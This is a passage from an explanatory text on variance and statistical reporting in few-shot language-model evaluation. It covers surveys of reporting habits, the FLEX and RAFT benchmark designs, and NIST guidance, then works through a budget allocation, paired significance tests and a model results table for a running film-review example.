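Newer surveys suggest that reporting habits depend on the field. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In graph machine learning, which studies networks such as molecules or social ties, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found standard deviations in 36.4% of papers from 2017 and in roughly 80% since 2022. A paper counted if more than 30% of its results had a standard deviation, so it could count even if most of its results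 lacked one.

Prompts get even less documentation. In a survey of software engineering papers, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 16.43% gave the exact model version and 53.5% gave no sign that the researchers had refined their prompts. Some of these researchers probably did so without reporting it, so readers can't tell how many tries the published score took.

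Leaving out intervals makes later comparisons harder. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the models in 24 papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. The 24 papers reported scores without intervals. By score alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. In significance tests, it was better on 8 and worse on 30, and the tests were inconclusive on the other 8.

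### What few-shot benchmarks fix in advance

FLEX, the benchmark by Bragg and colleagues, specifies how to draw the labelled examples. For each test problem, it chooses the number of examples separately for each class, from one to five, so the classes are usually unbalanced. It provides no validation examples.

Bragg and colleagues also worked out how to divide a computing budget between the number of problems and the number of test examples in each. For every possible division, they simulated 1,000 experiments and measured how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. That share was within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 problems. Their 90 problems, with about 470 test examples each, took 48 hours on a graphics processor. Another 12 hours would have narrowed the intervals by only 9%.

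Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) designed *RAFT* to imitate real use. They collected 11 classification tasks that someone needed done, such as finding reports of drug side effects, and released 50 labelled examples for each, roughly the number that users of a classification tool had been willing to label. They drew the examples at random without balancing the classes and provided no validation set. They also kept the test labels private and scored entries once a week, to limit what entrants could learn from repeated submissions.

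RAFT gives every entrant the same 50 examples, which is fair but doesn't show how accuracy would change with a different 50. BUFFET's three fixed sets per language give a little of that information, and FLEX's 90 problems give much more.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on a smaller scale in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. For each task and number of demonstrations, they drew ten sets of demonstrations in advance and used every set for all the test questions, so each set has its own accuracy. They report the mean and standard deviation of these ten accuracies and note that the standard deviation includes noise from sampling the answers.

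### Official guidance and conference checklists

NIST, the United States standards agency, issued two relevant documents in early 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidelines on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

The second, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that researchers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the questions in the test set (the developer's 200 reviews), and generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (film reviews in general). NIST recommends that researchers state which one they are estimating and what assumptions the estimate depends on.

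The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as advice for outside evaluators. The document recommends scoring all models by the same rules, but allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who revise a prompt should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

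Under the NeurIPS checklist, which *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reproduces, authors should state what varied between runs and whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that run out of range. For example, Method A's mean plus or minus two standard deviations goes from 61% to an impossible 103%.

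Authors can complete a checklist without following the practices it covers. The AAAI conference's checklist includes a question on whether the paper states how many runs were used to compute each result, and the answer for *LLMs Know More Than Words* (2025) is "no".

### A protocol for the film reviews

Most of the decisions in a fair comparison come before the first score. For the developer with the film reviews, they could go in this order:

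1. **Name the population of configurations.** For example: random sets of sixteen reviews from a stated pool, eight per class, in any order, with any seed and one of three listed prompt formats. A minimum or a failure rate has no clear meaning without this.
2. **Give both methods the same labels.** In each run, both methods learn from the same sixteen reviews. If fine-tuning needs four of them to choose a checkpoint, they come out of the sixteen. In-context learning may use its sixteen differently, but it gets no more labels and no more tries at choosing a prompt.
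3. **Use the same test set and the same scoring rule.** Decide in advance what happens to unreadable answers, and count them.
4. **Set the failure threshold.** Here it is the employer's 75%. A researcher who picks it after seeing the scores can make either method look safer.
5. **Draw all the configurations and save the list.** It should identify the reviews, their order, the format and the seed for every run. Bragg and colleagues' software computes checksums for its draws, so that others can confirm they have the same ones.
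6. **Run the whole list.** A run that crashes can be repeated with the same configuration. A run that finishes with a terrible score stays in.

Šuppa and Kopčan followed a similar rule, fixing each test set and the wording of its question before they sent any test item to the model.

When the methods being compared differ, researchers should explain what the seed and the prompt format control in each one. If method A compares the probabilities of two labels, its seed does little except shuffle the demonstrations, while method B's seed also sets the starting values of new weights. The prompt format may not apply to B at all if it uses standard fine-tuning.

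### How to divide a budget of sixty runs

Suppose the developer can run each method 60 times. They could combine ten example sets, three prompt formats and two seeds. This gives $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ runs, but far fewer than 60 independent observations, because each run shares its sixteen reviews with five others and its format with nineteen others. A bad set of reviews can lower accuracy in all six runs that use it.

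To see how much this matters, let $\sigma_S^2$ be the variance due to the example set, $\sigma_F^2$ the variance due to the format, $\sigma_{SF}^2$ the variance due to particular combinations of the two, and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance due to the seed. The variance of the mean over the 60 runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{10} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_{SF}^2}{30} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{60}.$$

Only the last term has 60 in the denominator. If the standard deviation were 4 points for the example set and 2 points for each of the other three, a single run would have a variance of $16+4+4+4 = 28$, or a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Treating the 60 runs as independent would give a standard error of $5.3/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.7 points. The formula gives 1.8 points, about the same as nine independent runs would give.

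Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a general version. If single runs have variance $V$ and the average correlation between two runs is $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term shrinks as runs are added, but the second approaches $\rho V$. In the 60-run design, $\rho$ is only about 0.10, yet the 60 runs give an estimate only as precise as nine independent runs would. With the same average correlation, no number of runs could give more precision than about ten independent runs.

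The remedy is to vary more things at once, so that the runs are less alike. Holding things fixed makes the runs agree more closely with each other, but the luck of whatever the researcher fixed affects every run, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested this on five machine learning tasks, including film reviews and RTE with BERT. Their ideal procedure repeats everything for each run, including the search for good settings, and takes 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Searching for settings once and reusing them takes 21 hours, about a fifty-first of the time. How good the cheap version is depends on what else varies:

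- With only new starting weights, 100 cheap runs were worth about two ideal ones, even on the task where this worked best.
- With only new data splits, they were worth between two and ten, depending on the task.
- With everything except the search varied, they were worth between two and 100.

These experiments used training sets of ordinary size. The choice of examples probably matters even more when there are only sixteen, which would strengthen the case for redrawing the training set.

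The table compares four ways to allocate the 60 runs, using the same invented standard deviations. The first column of standard errors applies if the developer cares only about the three listed formats. The second applies if those formats represent prompt formats in general.

| Design | Labelled reviews needed | Standard error, these three formats | Standard error, formats in general |
|---|---|---|---|
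| 2 sets × 3 formats × 10 seeds | 32 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 sets × 3 formats × 2 seeds | 160 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 sets × 3 formats × 1 seed | 320 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 sets, 20 with each format, new seed each time | 960 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Using a new example set for every run gives the most precise mean. It is also the best design for finding failures caused by a bad set of reviews, because extra seeds on the same set add no new reviews. However, 60 sets without overlap require 960 labelled reviews, which a researcher can get from a public dataset but a developer who has labelled 160 doesn't have.

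Researchers can also use the 10 × 3 × 2 design to find the cause of a failure. If a set fails in all six of its runs, the cause is its reviews, but if it fails with only one format, the cause is the combination of those reviews and that format.

The simplest analysis of the 60 runs averages the scores for each example set and method, then compares the ten pairs of averages. This accounts for there being only ten sets, but the results can't be generalized beyond the three formats. The minimum and the failure count should still come from individual runs. If five runs score 85% and one scores 52%, their average is 79.5%, which passes the 75% threshold even though one run failed.

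Failures need the same caution, because runs on the same set are not independent. If one of ten sets fails in all six of its runs, the evidence is one bad set in ten, which gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of 2% to 40%. Treating the result as 6 independent failures in 60 runs would wrongly narrow that interval to 5% to 20%.

### The ten runs as pairs

If both methods used the same sixteen reviews in run 1, the same new sixteen in run 2, and so on, the ten-run table contains ten pairs. Without shared reviews, matching by run number would mean nothing. The differences, A minus B, are:

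| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −30 | 11 |

The mean difference is 2.0 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 11.5. A paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{2.0}{11.5/\sqrt{10}} = 0.55.$$

With ten pairs, this gives a p-value of about 0.60 and a 95% interval from −6.2 to 10.2 points. The data are compatible with A being either clearly better or clearly worse on average.

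A sign test ignores the size of the differences and counts wins. A won nine of the ten pairs. If each method were equally likely to win a pair, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have probability

$$2 \times \frac{10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.02.$$

The t-test finds no significant difference and the sign test finds a significant advantage for A, but these results are compatible because they concern different claims. The t-test uses the average difference, which determines how many reviews a developer can expect to get right over many draws, while the sign test uses how often A beats B on the same draw. If A had scored 81% instead of 52% in run 9, it would still have lost that pair, so the sign test would still give p = 0.02, but the mean difference would rise to 4.9 points and $t$ to 4.7.

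The t-test also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and −30 is far from the rest. A common alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of wins and losses. It counts −30 as the largest difference but ignores how much larger it is, and gives a p-value of about 0.08. Because the p-value could be 0.60, 0.08 or 0.02 depending on the test, a researcher should pick the test before seeing the results.

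The minimum accuracy shows how badly a run can go, unlike the average or the number of wins. B's minimum is 25 points higher than A's, but a single failure isn't enough to show that A fails more often.

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer the share of paired runs that A wins, which here is 90% (nine of ten). They would call A better if a bootstrap interval for this share has a lower end above 50%, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and an upper end above 75%, so that the advantage is large enough to matter. The interval here is roughly 70% to 100%, so A passes. In simulations with 50 runs, this rule produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing the difference in averages with a typical published gain missed about 90% of them.

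The rule works well for deciding which method usually scores higher. But its result would be the same if A had scored 0% in run 9, so a developer who can't tolerate failures also needs the minimum accuracy and the failure rate.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because a good or bad set of reviews tends to affect both methods. Here, though, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points with pairing and 3.4 without, because the two rows have a correlation of −0.49, mostly due to run 9. Pairing does show that the training reviews in run 9 were not bad for every method, since B scored 82% with them, equal to its best result, while A failed.

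### A model results table

The developer's results fit in a small table. The intervals after the failure counts are Wilson intervals for the true failure rate.

| | Method A | Method B | A minus B, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 10 | 10 pairs |
| Mean accuracy | 82.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 (95% interval −6.2 to 10.2) |
| Standard deviation | 10.6 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Lowest | 52 | 77 | −30 |
| Highest | 88 | 82 | 11 |
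| Runs below 75% | 1 of 10 (2% to 40%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 28%) | – |
| Pairs won | 9 | 1 | – |

The caption should let a reader repeat the experiment without searching the appendix:

> Accuracies are percentages on the same 200 test reviews. In each run, both methods used the same sixteen labelled reviews, eight per class. Every run had a new random set, order and seed, while the prompt format and settings stayed fixed. The predicted label is the one the model gives the higher probability, so there are no unreadable answers. The 75% limit was set before the first run. Standard deviations use $n-1$, and the interval for the difference describes accuracy on these 200 reviews.

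The abstract can report the result in one sentence: "Over ten paired draws of sixteen reviews, A averaged 2.0 points more than B (95% interval −6.2 to 10.2) and won nine draws, but scored 52% in the tenth, while B never fell below 77%." A reader who needs 75% accuracy would choose B after reading this, but A after reading the shorter "A outperforms B by two points".

An experiment with several prompt formats should also report the mean accuracy of the worst format and the accuracy of the worst single run, in an extra column or a second table. If the model writes its answers out, the table should also include the share of answers that the scorer couldn't parse. For hosted models, the caption should give the exact model version and date, because these models can change without notice.

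Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried about 10,000 seeds on one image recognition task. Most scores lay close to the mean, but the best and worst were almost two points apart, which is enough to publish as an improvement. Picard similarly recommends that researchers vary the seed and, if possible, the data split, and report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

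Evaluations of AI agents have a comparable pair of measures. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows advice to report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Together they show what the agent can do and how reliably it does it. Both cover repeated attempts at one task, so they don't replace the minimum accuracy over example sets.

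### Publish every run

The full list of runs should accompany any summary table, because no summary suits all readers equally well. The list needs only one row per run, with the identifiers of the labelled reviews, their order, the format, the seed and the accuracy for each method. A company that needs 80% accuracy can then count the runs that fall below it, and a researcher with only five runs of a rival method can compare minima over equal numbers of runs. Readers can also check the arithmetic, which would have helped with several of the inconsistent figures in the studies above.

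The individual answers are also worth publishing, because Zhou, Savova and Wang found that runs with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on many questions. For 60 runs on 200 reviews, the 12,000 labels per method fit in a very small file. With these labels, others can measure consistency and fit the kind of statistical model that NIST recommends, which separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks but answered individual questions much more consistently on one than on the other.

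### A cheaper version

Sixty runs are impractical if each one requires fine-tuning a very large model. A smaller design uses six example sets and runs both methods once on each, with a new seed for every run. If both methods use prompt formats, it assigns each of the three formats to two sets. This takes 12 runs and still varies the examples, the seed and any prompt format, so the mean doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

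Six pairs are better than five because the sign test can't reach the usual 5% level with only five. Even if one method wins all five, the p-value is 0.06, while winning all six gives 0.03.

The settings can come from earlier work or from one search on other tasks, following the same reasoning as Bouthillier and colleagues' low-compute procedure. The shared settings may suit one method better, and more runs won't reveal this. For a model that takes a lot of compute to train but little to query, a larger test set is the improvement that requires the least compute. It makes each run's score more precise, though it doesn't add any draws.

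The paper should list all six pairs of scores and leave out percentiles, which mean little with six values. It should also make only cautious claims about failures, because six runs have a 53% chance of missing a failure that happens one time in ten. The true standard deviation could be 2.5 times the measured one. In the ten-run table, 40% of the possible sets of six runs leave out run 9, and in each of those sets A beats B in all six runs and never scores below 83%.

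More than six runs may be necessary if the test set is small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on three mathematics benchmarks were still volatile after averaging five runs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) offers a sensible limit for researchers whose budget allows only one run per method. It accepts a single seed for a measurement whose variation the researcher can bound from that run alone, but not for a two-point accuracy gain from training, because differences between seeds can easily be larger. A leads B by exactly two points, but a developer who ran only the first draw would have seen A ahead by four, and one who ran only the ninth would have seen A behind by thirty.
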